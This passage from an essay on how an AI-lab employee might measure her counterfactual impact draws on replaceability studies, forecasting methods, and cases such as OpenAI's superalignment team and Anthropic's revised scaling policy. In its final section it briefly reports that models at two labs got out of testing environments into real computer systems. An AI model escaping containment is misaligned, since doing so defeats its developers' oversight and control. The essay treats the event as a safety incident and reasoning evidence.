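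There are very few frontier labs, and nearly all of them employ evaluation staff like her, some of whom were probably arguing for the same rule. Comparing her lab with the others is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened with no advocate. It is more useful for judging whether someone else in her post would have pushed as she did, and it suggests that often they would.

Labs also copy each other. If three rivals adopted the rule because her lab did, their adoption is part of her effect, but someone simply counting adoptions would take it as proof that she made no difference. If her lab copied a rival, her memo may have been irrelevant. Sam Altman agreed with Dario Amodei's call for slower progress very soon after it appeared, so one company's decision can spread within a few days. The dates help a little, because adoptions that came before her lab had announced or leaked anything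 can't be copies of it.

Comparisons inside the lab avoid some of this. If another product team releases models without an evaluation researcher, she can see how long its tests run. But managers assigned researchers to the products they worried about most, which may explain any difference she finds.

### Asking people who haven't seen her figure

She probably underestimates how well things would have gone without her. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2018) surveyed entrants in a business plan competition that was also an experiment, with prizes averaging $50,000. He asked winners how their firms would have done if they had lost, and losers how theirs would have done if they had won, then compared the answers with the real effect of winning. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. Losers were about right on whether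 they would be running a firm, though perhaps only because that effect was close to its maximum, and they greatly overestimated how much winning would have made their firms grow. The answers also did not show which kinds of entrants gained most.

The researcher is in the winners' position, so her 0.42 is probably too low. Outsiders' estimates may not be much more accurate, since the losers also overestimated the money's effect, though they never received it. A colleague who thinks good memos change minds will share her optimism even if he has never seen her figure.

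An employee who sends managers a memo asking them to postpone a launch can have three colleagues separately estimate the chance that the managers postpone if nobody writes to them. She gives the colleagues half a page on how things stood the day before she sent the memo, covering the launch date, which teams had signed off, and the known problems. She leaves out her own probabilities so that the colleagues won't anchor on them. Hindsight bias affects colleagues too, so she should ask before the decision, or ask people elsewhere in the company who haven't heard the outcome.

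If their median is 0.50, her starting estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17, and the same two pieces of evidence raise it to 0.32 instead of 0.51.

Karger and colleagues study how to reward careful estimates when no outcome will ever settle the question. In their method, reciprocal scoring, two panels work separately, and each forecaster earns more the closer her estimate is to the other panel's median. They first tested it on questions whose outcomes could be checked. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third group that wasn't held accountable for accuracy. Panels of superforecasters then used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and their estimates converged. The work is a preprint, and convergence doesn't prove that the panels were right.

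The method works badly in a lab because it discourages people from using what only they know. If a forecaster has a fact that the other panel lacks, she scores better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues rely on large panels to solve this. If each of fifty people has a 10 per cent chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 per cent. With three people, the chance is 73 per cent. Inside a lab, often only two or three people know the fact that matters, such as a customer's quiet request for another fortnight.

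If she asks the launch lead whether the memo changed his mind, he will probably overstate its effect. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people exaggerate when a survey asks how much something changed their opinion, and exaggerate much less if they first state the opinion they hold now. The paper also proposes another format, in which people give their present view and then imagine how they would have answered without the information. She might ask how long he thinks the test needs, and then what he would have said if he had never read the memo. The second answer is still a guess, but it addresses the counterfactual she is trying to record.

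Having someone else ask is better still. BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative impact assessment protocol* describes interviewers who, where possible, don't know which project they are assessing or who commissioned the research, so they can't steer people towards it. A friend who doesn't know which decision she cares about could ask a few managers why release dates moved this year. If two of them bring up the memo unprompted, that is stronger evidence than the same two agreeing when she mentions it.

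### Tossing a coin over small things

Her log compares decisions she contested with decisions she let pass, but she chose which to contest. She could choose at random instead. The best-known precedent is a website where undecided people tossed a virtual coin, and heads usually meant making the change they were considering. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) collected 22,511 usable tosses over about a year, on questions from dieting to quitting a job.

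People followed the coin toss surprisingly often. Two months later, those who got heads were 24.9 percentage points more likely than those who got tails to report having made the change. After six months the gap was 21.1 points, which Levitt takes as a sign that the coin partly sped up changes people would have made anyway. The effect was only about a third as large for important decisions.

At two months, people who had made a change said they were happier than people who hadn't, but when Levitt used only the differences in behavior that the coin had produced, the effect was close to zero. The people who chose to change had been different to begin with, so comparing the two groups directly was misleading. By six months a benefit did appear, and it came entirely from the important decisions. Levitt's peer-reviewed version (2021) reports the same result.

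His volunteers were undecided people, many of whom already followed his work, and they reported their own behaviour. He received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. People who had acted on the coin toss may have been more likely to reply, so he thinks his estimates of its influence on decisions are probably upper limits.

The researcher has one advantage over Levitt because she can obey her coin every time. She might have twenty minor concerns in a year, such as a confusing chart in a report or a meeting that clashes with the testing schedule. She sorts them into ten pairs of about equal weight, writes down what would count as the lab fixing each one, and tosses a coin to decide which concern in each pair to raise first. After a month she checks which of the twenty the lab has fixed, then raises the rest. She doesn't have time to argue about everything at once anyway,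 so letting a coin set the order does little harm.

Suppose the lab fixes six of the ten concerns she raised and three of the ten she didn't. That suggests that about three in ten of the minor concerns she raises get fixed because she raised them. But if speaking up made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 18 per cent of the time. She would need about 44 concerns in all for the same gap to reach two standard deviations. Spillovers also make the comparison less reliable, since a manager who fixes a chart she raised may fix the one next to it too.

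She must never leave a serious safety concern to chance. She immediately raises anything that could get someone hurt, any test result that bears on a launch, any security hole, and any suspected breach of the law or the lab's own rules. She sorts her concerns before she tosses, and if she is unsure whether one is minor, she raises it. If a concern she had set aside turns out to be worse than she thought, she drops the experiment and raises it.

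This rule means the coin can only measure her influence where little is at stake. Levitt's coin had less effect on people's important decisions, and a lab will probably correct a chart more readily than move a launch, so she shouldn't use the three-in-ten figure for her memo.

### Was she one of the causes?

People who evaluate aid programmes and campaigns face the same difficulty, and many of them use contribution analysis. *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) gives six steps. The evaluator sets out the question of attribution, develops a theory of how the programme was supposed to bring about the change and what could go wrong, and gathers the existing evidence on that theory. The evaluator then writes an account of the programme's contribution and the challenges to it, looks for more evidence, and revises the account.

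The researcher did the second step when she joined and wrote down the four steps by which she expected to get the launch rule adopted. If the lab adopts the rule, she can check those four steps against what happened. She then considers the challenges to her account, which are her team lead's existing support for the rule and the rival's similar one. She could also compare the wording. Her proposal probably shaped the lab's rule if that rule reproduces her limit on the test score, but it may have had no effect if the rule reproduces the rival's text.

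According to a passage quoted in TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing*, written for British universities, it is reasonable to conclude that the programme was "a contributory cause" if the steps took place and the evaluator has accounted for the other major influences. This doesn't mean that the outcome depended on the programme. Each of the eight people who signed the letter to the head of the lab was a contributory cause of the postponement, but the postponement didn't depend on any one of them. The consultancy Itad's guide to evaluating advocacy, *Tools and Tips* (2021), therefore recommends contribution analysis for questions about the roles that different people played and advises against it for establishing attribution.

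Used alone, contribution analysis will nearly always lead an active employee to conclude that she contributed. It is more useful for organising her search for evidence, which she can then weigh using process tracing. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2016) applies this combination to a teaching programme meant to improve girls' results at school and concludes that it works better than either method alone. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes a similar hybrid, contribution tracing, which evaluators applied to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. It gives them explicit criteria for what evidence to collect and how confident to be in it.

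### "You made all these numbers up"

This estimate still rests on the researcher's own judgement. Nobody measured the 0.6, the 0.1 or the 0.42, and someone who wants credit for the delay can choose numbers that give it to her. If the launch lead would have cited her memo three times in ten, rather than one in ten, whatever the reason for the delay, the final figure drops from 0.51 to 0.26. A starting estimate of 0.10 would have given 0.21, and one of 0.50 would have given 0.71. She should write "somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7" in her journal and show 0.51 only as an intermediate figure in her working.

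But she will have a view about whether she caused the delay even if she doesn't write it down. As Holland argued, every causal claim needs assumptions that usually can't be tested, so a written estimate should be compared with other ways of guessing. Writing down the numbers splits the guess into parts, and the friend can object to one part without rejecting the rest. Some of the parts can also be checked. The 0.1 is an estimate of how often this launch lead credits a staff memo when he is delaying for some other reason. She and a colleague on the launch team can read his last ten announcements and see whether he thanks somebody for a memo every time.

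## Testing the claim that someone else would do the work

The memo was a single event, and the researcher could look for evidence about it in minutes and announcements. The replaceability claim concerns a whole job, often one she hasn't started. People usually state it in a sentence, but it has several steps:

1. If she declined the job, the lab would hire someone else.
2. It would do so soon.
3. The new hire would be about as able as she is.
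4. He would do the same things in the job.
5. So declining would change nothing.
6. So she may accept.

Steps 1 to 4 are predictions about the lab, and she can collect evidence on each. "Declining would change nothing" follows only if they hold almost exactly. If the new hire is a little worse or starts a little later, declining does change something, and she has to work out how much. "So she may accept" is a moral conclusion, which she can't establish by keeping a journal.

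### From "it changes nothing" to "I may do it"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare but could take a research job in it. If George refuses, the job will go to a more zealous man. Williams denied that the better outcome of George taking the job settles what he should do. 80,000 Hours gives a blunter case in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Most moral theories that don't judge acts purely by their results hold that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway.

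80,000 Hours helped to spread the replaceability argument. In its 2015 post, it still defends the argument but apologises for some early uses of it. The organisation had sometimes suggested that a person's direct work typically makes almost no difference, and had used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs.

The argument shows that an employee's impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. If half of an engineer's harmful work would not have been done without her, she has still caused that half, which may be a lot. People have also wrongly assumed that they would add little by doing good work because someone else would do it. 80,000 Hours feared that this had put some of them off joining excellent organisations, including itself.

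The post adds that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation, and can encourage others to do the same. An employee can record some of these effects. For example, if two friends apply to the lab after she joins, she can ask each whether they would have applied if she hadn't joined.

### The next name on the list

An offer is some evidence, as 80,000 Hours argues, that she is better than the runner-up, but the gap may be small. If 100 people apply for a post and their interview scores follow a bell curve, the top scorer will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the runner-up about 2.15. Suppose that half of any lead disappears once people start work, because interviews are imperfect, and that one standard deviation of ability adds 40 per cent of an average applicant's output. The top scorer would then produce 1.50 times as much as an average applicant,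 and the runner-up 1.43 times. The lab would lose about 5 per cent of the top scorer's output by hiring the runner-up, and even the fifth-ranked applicant would do nearly 90 per cent as much as the first.

I made up the 40 per cent and the halving, but with most plausible figures, a large pool of applicants and imperfect interviews will bring the top few candidates close together. The gap is wider for rare skills. If only three people could do the job, the expected gap in scores between the first and the second is more than twice as large as with 100 candidates.

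Two further arguments support the replaceability claim. Managers choose most of what a new engineer works on, so the runner-up for her job would get much the same tasks. Several labs also pursue similar research at once, so even if nobody else at her lab would have had a particular idea, someone at a rival may have it within months. For an ordinary engineering post on a large team, I think the next hire would often be about as able. It is less certain that he would start soon or do the same things, and there is some evidence on both predictions.

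### What happens when a worker dies

Unexpected deaths let economists study how firms cope when workers are removed almost at random. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social-security records to study about 34,000 such deaths at firms with between three and 30 full-time employees. They left out anyone who had been in hospital or had a long sickness absence in the previous five years. They matched each worker who died with a living worker with the same age, sex and education level and similar pay, at a firm of the same size, and compared the two firms over the following years.

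They counted employees once a year, so the first count came about six months after a death on average. By then the firms had 0.34 fewer employees than the comparison firms. The net loss from each death was 0.87 of a worker, because about 13 per cent of the matched workers had also left their jobs by then. The firms had therefore replaced roughly 60 per cent of that loss. At the second count they were still short by 0.12 of a worker, and after that the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

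Firms that lost a worker hired people who were older and more experienced than those they would otherwise have taken on, so they seem to have looked for someone like the person they had lost. Even so, the remaining workers' pay rose by about 0.7 per cent in the first year and they became slightly more likely to stay, which wouldn't happen if firms could simply hire an equivalent worker. From these changes, Jäger and colleagues estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of a year's salary, depending on the assumptions in their model. Surveys of firms usually put hiring and training costs at about one month's pay.

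A frontier lab differs from these firms. They had 14 employees on average, and the typical worker who died was a 46-year-old man with an apprenticeship. A lab recruits from a much larger pool. The deaths also resemble resignations more than declined offers, because the workers had been at their firms for about nine years and their knowledge of the firm was lost with them. When a candidate declines an offer, the lab loses no such knowledge and has just interviewed the runner-up. An employee who was easy to replace when she got her offer may be much harder to replace three years later, so she needs a new estimate when she decides whether to stay.

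The study's results also suggest that specialists may be harder to replace. When someone in a highly skilled or managerial job died, the pay of colleagues in other occupations fell, perhaps because their work had depended on that person. The effects on colleagues in the same occupation were larger where few people nearby did that kind of work, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

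### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Studies of scientists show more about whether a successor would do the same things. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, examined 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed lower.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied whole fields. It used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify the small fields of 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compared these with similar fields whose leading scientist had lived. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the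 total rose by around 5 per cent, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The rise in papers by non-collaborators grew over time, and after five years it fully offset the collaborators' decline.

The extra papers came mostly from scientists who had worked in other fields. These papers addressed the field's central questions but drew on newer research, mostly didn't build on the dead scientist's work, and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leading scientists. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that those scientists had used their control of grants or journals to keep newcomers out, but fewer outsiders came in where close collaborators held such control after the death. Graff Zivin told Inverse, in *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, that the team isn't claiming that stars are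 bad for science.

So in these fields other people did take over, but they did different work. If the researcher turned down the evaluation job, the lab might hire someone who tests models in another way. Her impact would then be the difference between the two approaches, which a count of finished tests wouldn't show. Her approach might also be the worse one, and an employee who thinks the lab needs her should take that possibility seriously.

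Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", where equipment costs so much that a few large teams make up the whole field. Frontier AI is much closer to that than to the small biology fields they studied, because an outsider with a new idea about training large models also needs chips to try it. The scientists in the study were also stars, from the top 5 per cent of their profession, and most lab employees aren't.

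### Salaries and chips

80,000 Hours says that some safety roles are very hard to fill because they require experience and a detailed understanding of the risks. It also takes high pay and fast hiring across AI companies as signs of a talent shortage, but these are only indirect evidence about any particular post. Labs may be bidding for the same few people, so that each can fill a vacancy only by creating one elsewhere. High pay also attracts more applicants to ordinary posts, making them easier to fill. An employee therefore can't tell from her salary how replaceable she is.

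A shortage of chips would also reduce what she adds. If a team has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month and already proposes 150, an extra researcher can't increase the number it runs. She helps only if her proposals are better than the weakest ones that would have run without her. If chips instead sit idle because nobody has time to use them, she adds every experiment she can set up. The shorter the lab is of chips, the less it loses by leaving her post empty, which strengthens the replaceability claim.

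A safety researcher's impact depends partly on whose experiments hers displace. If the lab reserves a fixed share of its chips for safety work, the chips she uses come from a colleague doing similar work. If that share grows with the number of safety staff, they come from other research, some of which may be making models more powerful. She can ask how the lab divides its chips, and record which of her experiments ran and what they displaced.

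### When the replacement is a model

The lab might also hand some of her work to an AI system. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. In August 2026, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* reports, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. This may be because much of the extra code adds little, or because research depends more on other things than on writing code.

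BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* describes a test of how well models decide what to try next in research. Anthropic showed models research sessions up to the point where the human researcher took a wrong turn. Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher 64 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for an older model. Because the test used only sessions in which the researcher was about to make a mistake, it doesn't show that the model chooses better than researchers in general. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model.

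How far this makes an engineer replaceable depends on how much the model's work depends on the person directing it. Suppose the model does four fifths of the job equally well whoever is in charge, and the next-best hire is 85 per cent as good as she is at the rest. He then does 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85, or 97 per cent, as much as she would. But if the model's work is only as good as the instructions and checks it gets, a hire who directs it 15 per cent less well gets 15 per cent less out of all of it. The first case probably fits a fault that has a clear test for whether the fix works, and the second fits choosing a line of research. One engineer in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* hadn't written a line of code in five months, so whatever that engineer added came from directing and checking. (Four fifths of the code is not four fifths of the job, so the 97 per cent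 is only an illustration.)

Models also help colleagues cover an empty post. If colleagues could do 30 per cent of an absent engineer's work in 2024, the lab lost 0.7 of a post's output. If they can now do 65 per cent, but each filled post produces twice as much, the lab loses 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 of a 2024 post's output. The amount of work that depends on her is unchanged, although the share has halved.

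A baseline she wrote when she joined may therefore be out of date within a year. She should update it at each six-month review and judge each period against the estimate that applied at the time.

### What to record about a post

In its 2015 post, 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. A recruiter who wants her to accept has a reason to say that the team can't manage without her, so she should also ask when the job opened, when the last person hired for a similar job started, and whether there is another finalist. She writes the answers down the same day, with a forecast such as "If I decline, there is a 70% chance that someone will start in this job by 1 March". If she declines, she can often check the forecast against the lab's jobs page or staff announcements. If she accepts, she can never score that forecast, but she can make similar ones about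 other vacancies on her team.

After a year of this she might have five vacancies in her log. The lab filled three after one, two and three months, and two are still open after five and eight months. Averaging only the filled posts gives two months, which is too low because it leaves out the hardest posts to fill. The median of all five is three months, however long the other two stay open.

She will find it harder to learn about the runner-up, because hiring files are confidential. Members of the hiring panel may be allowed to tell her whether they had a second candidate they would have hired, without naming him. If she does learn who he was, where he went next greatly affects the calculation below.

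Successors are easier to observe. When a colleague leaves, the record keeper lists what he did in his last six months. Six months after his successor starts, she checks which of those things the successor has done. If two successors have together done 17 of the 20 things on their predecessors' lists, the rate is 85 per cent. She should also write down anything new that they did, since the biologists who entered a field after a scientist died often did valuable work that the dead scientist wouldn't have done.

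The three missing items may matter more than the 85 per cent figure. If the successors did all the work that got releases out on time but dropped three safety checks, the departed colleagues were replaceable in the work that speeds up the lab and hard to replace in the work that makes it safer. An employee who fears the lab's products would then have a better reason to stay than the figure suggests. She would have a weaker reason than it suggests if the successors kept the checks but were slower with the releases. She should therefore keep separate lists for the two kinds of work.

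### The sum over two years

The researcher expects that the next-best hire would produce 85 per cent as much per month as she would, and would start three months later. Over two years he would work for 21 months and produce as much as she would in 17.85 months (0.85 × 21). She would work all 24 months, so the difference is 6.15 months of her work, or about 26 per cent of her output. Three of those months come from his later start and 3.15 from his lower monthly output.

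| Next hire's output compared with hers | How late he starts | Share of her two years' output that depends on her |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 month | 9% |
| 95% | 3 months | 17% |
| 85% | 3 months | 26% |
| 75% | 6 months | 44% |

If the interview example is realistic, and the runner-up is about 95 per cent as good, most of her impact comes from the three months' delay. She would then learn more from hiring speed than from any comparison of talent, and hiring speed is also easier to measure.

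The figures in the table apply only if the lab would hire someone else. If there is a one-in-five chance that it would leave the post empty for the whole two years, and colleagues couldn't cover any of the work, her share rises from 26 per cent to 0.8 × 0.256 + 0.2 × 1, or about 40 per cent. A fairly small chance of an empty post can therefore matter more than the difference between her and the runner-up.

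For an engineer whose work makes models more powerful, the 26 per cent is the share of the harm that she adds by taking the job. If her two years of work bring a dangerous model forward by ten days, her taking the job accounts for about two and a half of them. How much that matters depends on how dangerous she thinks the model is.

The calculation also covers only her own lab. 80,000 Hours points out that the person she displaces is free to work elsewhere, which is good if he would go to another charity but may be bad if the job is at a frontier lab. Suppose that a rival lab hires him into a post it would otherwise have left empty, and that he starts there on the day he would have started at hers. He then does the same amount of frontier work whether she accepts or declines, so by accepting she adds all of her own work to the industry's total. In that case, 26 per cent of her output depends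 on her at her own lab, but all of it does across the industry. If he would instead have left AI altogether, 26 per cent is right for both the lab and the industry.

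## Testing the claim that staying inside changes the lab

The two-year sum covers the researcher's ordinary output. She took the job for another reason, which was to get the lab to adopt a launch rule that it might not adopt without her. That plan depends on the influence-from-within claim, which people also tend to state in one sentence although it has several steps:

1. I will be heard.
2. Being heard will change decisions.
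3. The changes will last.
4. They will be for the better.
5. They will outweigh what my work adds to the danger.

Employees usually have the most evidence for "I will be heard", because managers at a lab often ask for opinions. The other steps are harder to check. "Being heard will change decisions" is true only of decisions that would otherwise have gone another way, which is why she wrote a paired forecast. "The changes will last" needs a second, later deadline, since a lab can adopt a rule in November and drop it the next summer. "They will be for the better" can be false even if she gets everything she asks for. For instance, a good score on her test might make managers careless about dangers it doesn't cover.

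Even modest doubts about each step can make her expected impact small. In her paired forecast, she estimated her contribution to the rule's adoption at 0.15. Suppose she also thinks that the rule, once adopted, has a 0.6 chance of surviving for two more years, and that it has a 0.8 chance of doing good and a 0.2 chance of doing equal harm. Her expected contribution is then 0.15 × 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.05 of a lasting, useful rule. That could still justify a year's work if the rule might prevent a disaster, but she has to weigh it against any danger her work adds.

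### Cheap changes and expensive ones

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and explained why that July in an interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He described three ways to reduce risk that suit a company competing at the frontier. It can invent safeguards cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can earn a reputation for responsibility that helps it hire, so that rivals have to compete on responsibility too. It can also tell the world how the most powerful models behave, whatever its rivals do.

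He compared the first of these with a campaign that Open Philanthropy funded to get food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. He said that ten protesters could be enough to win a pledge, and that companies had kept perhaps half or more of their pledges. The method works only for changes that cost a company little. Carlsmith is similarly wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing good things at great cost to its business.

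If they are right, an employee should expect the lab to agree to changes that require little sacrifice and refuse those that require a lot. She can check this by noting in her log what the lab would have to give up for each request. Suppose it grants nine of fifteen requests that require almost no sacrifice and none of the five that would delay a release. Her overall success rate of 45 per cent is then very weak evidence about whether the lab would hold back a dangerous model because she asked.

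Karnofsky's three models describe what a company can do, but an employee needs to know what the company would do differently because she works there. If Anthropic would publish the same test results without her, their value is no reason for her to join. Some of his own reasons for joining also apply to few other people. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he expected that people wouldn't see him as neutral wherever he worked, and he lost little independence by joining. A researcher the public sees as independent would lose more. He told Wiblin that he didn't think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should work at Anthropic.

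80,000 Hours advises counting influence over a lab only as a bonus. To follow that advice, the researcher can value the job again with her influence set to zero. If the testing work alone makes the job worth taking, she loses little by being wrong about the 0.15. Otherwise, her decision depends on a guess about a committee she has never met.

Four public cases show how such forecasts might have fared.

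### A condition that Carlsmith set himself

Before joining Anthropic in November 2025, Carlsmith worried that the job would restrict what he could say in public. He agreed to get the company's approval for writing about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, provided he made clear that he spoke only for himself and kept the communications staff informally updated. He still hoped to do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted, and wrote that he would see being unable to do so as a strong reason to leave.

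Few employees publish anything so specific, but he would have trouble scoring it, because only he can judge how much writing he wants to do, and a busy year at a lab could change that without his noticing. He could have written instead: "By November 2026 I will have published at least six essays on AI that aren't about my job, and nobody at Anthropic will have asked me to drop one (0.8)." (The numbers are invented.) He also meant to finish a series of essays on how to keep advanced AI under control, so the date of the last essay would have made a good test.

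In March 2026 he gave a talk at Yale Law School about the document that sets out Claude's character, and said again that he was speaking only for himself. The talk doesn't show whether his condition held, because it concerned his work at Anthropic, which the agreement treated separately. He was still at the company, but he would have been there whether the condition had held or he had not enforced it.

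*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) may be weaker evidence of Carlsmith's influence than its title page suggests. It sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model, and it names Amanda Askell and Carlsmith as lead authors. Anthropic published it on 21 January, about two months after Carlsmith arrived. But Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user had already got Claude Opus 4.5, released late in 2025, to recite a long document about its values. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used that document in training.

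A version of the constitution existed before Carlsmith can have done much work on it. His influence on the text is the difference between the published constitution and the one that Askell and the others would have published without him, which may have been very similar. He could compare the leaked version with the published one, mark the passages he proposed, and ask Askell which of them she would have written anyway. This wouldn't show whether those passages changed how Claude behaves.

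### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. A researcher who joined because of that promise would have found it hard to judge whether OpenAI was keeping it. The promise could mean a fifth of those chips for the whole four years, or a fifth of the work they could do in that time, handed out whenever managers chose. Under the second reading, a manager could still say after a year of getting little that the rest was coming.

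A forecast about the team itself would have been clearer, such as "The team will still exist, with its own budget of chips, in July 2025". That forecast would have failed within a year. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports that the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and that OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, according to the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, more general AI remained.

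This is fairly strong evidence against "the changes will last", and weaker evidence against the earlier steps. The team and the promise may have existed only because its founders argued for them. If so, they did change a decision, for ten months. The rest depended on events no team member controlled. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the matter was settled in November 2023, when Altman lost his job and got it back within days, and three safety-minded directors left the board. If a researcher had made ten forecasts about OpenAI, that week's events would probably have made several of them wrong.

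Some of the work also continued after the team ended. Kokotajlo said some of the remaining staff moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. A forecast that the team would survive would have been wrong, but a forecast that the research would continue might not have been.

An employee joining such a team now has a little evidence about how long it may last. OpenAI created a seven-person mission alignment team in 2024, and Tech Brew's *One exit after another* relays a report that the company had dissolved it by February 2026. Two teams are a tiny sample, but neither lasted much more than two years. Anyone who expects to have influence through a team should forecast how long it will exist before forecasting what it will achieve.

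### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Someone who joined that autumn because of the pledge could have forecast that it would still be in the policy three years later.

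She would have been wrong after 29 months. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the pledge with recommendations for the whole industry and a set of non-binding public goals for itself. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three earlier revisions, in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. The old policy also included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if its rivals made no similar ones, so anyone who had read it had a reason not to forecast 0.95.

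The pledge had some effect before Anthropic dropped it. In May 2025, the company switched on stricter protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick on these topics without something very like the policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to cooperate. An employee who helped write the first policy could therefore claim some lasting good, even though its most famous clause is gone.

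As far as outsiders can tell, the rewrite also shows an insider changing a decision. Karnofsky writes that he pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new version. But people tend to overstate their share of joint work, and the company had its own reasons to change course. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next danger thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no realistic way to meet the security requirements in that time without something close to a pause. Facing that choice, the company might well have dropped the pledge without him, though perhaps later. His counterfactual effect may have been to bring the change forward by some months and to shape what replaced the pledge, which includes regular public reports on the risks from Anthropic's models.

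People disagree about whether the change was for the better. Karnofsky argues that the old policy put enormous pressure on the company to judge its models safe, because judging them dangerous would have forced a costly pause with little public benefit. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and that the new version depends on trust. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says that people made career decisions because of it.

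Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it. Decision journals from 2023 would have supplied those details. An entry reading "I'm accepting because I think there is an 80 per cent chance that Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall short" would show that the writer relied on the pledge and that losing it removes one of her reasons for staying.

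Anthropic (2026) compared its original hopes for the policy with the results. It counted the stronger safeguards as a success, along with the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within a few months. It had also hoped that clear danger thresholds would create agreement about the risks and that governments would act faster, and it counted both as failures. This comparison is useful, and most companies never publish one. But the company assessed itself and didn't estimate what would have happened without its policy. METR and Karnofsky were already developing and promoting such policies in 2023, so other companies might have adopted them even if Anthropic hadn't gone first.

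Karnofsky's expectations for the new policy are harder to score than they need to be because he attaches no dates or probabilities to them. He is fairly optimistic that public goals will motivate staff even without the threat of a pause, and he hopes other companies will publish similar risk reports. He comes closest to a testable forecast when he writes that no frontier company will slow down by a significant amount, on its own, because of a policy like this. To make that testable, he would only need to define "significant" and set a date.

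### The letter and the break-ins

In July 2026, hundreds of AI employees called for a slowdown in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. A signer might have written a paired forecast at the time: "By 31 December, the head of a frontier lab will publicly call for slower progress (0.25 if we send the letter, 0.20 if we don't)". By September two lab heads had done so, Amodei in an essay and Altman in agreeing with it. The signer would score her 0.25 forecast against that outcome and might feel vindicated.

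Her 0.20 should have included the chance of a serious accident. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had got out of testing environments and into real computer systems. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (September 2026), both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections. Either company's leaders might then have called for slower progress even without a letter. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which reached more than 100 million people overnight in September, gave them another reason to do so.

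Process tracing can separate these causes a little. If the break-ins moved the executives, we would expect them to talk mainly about containment and monitoring, which is what both companies did first. If the letter moved them, we would expect them to talk about the pace of development. Amodei's essay, like the letter, was about pace. Suppose a signer had given a 0.2 chance that the essay depended on the letter. She thinks the essay had a 0.8 chance of being about pace if it depended on the letter and a 0.4 chance if it didn't, since Amodei had written about the dangers for years. Her estimate rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or one third. That figure is for the letter as a whole, not for her own signature.

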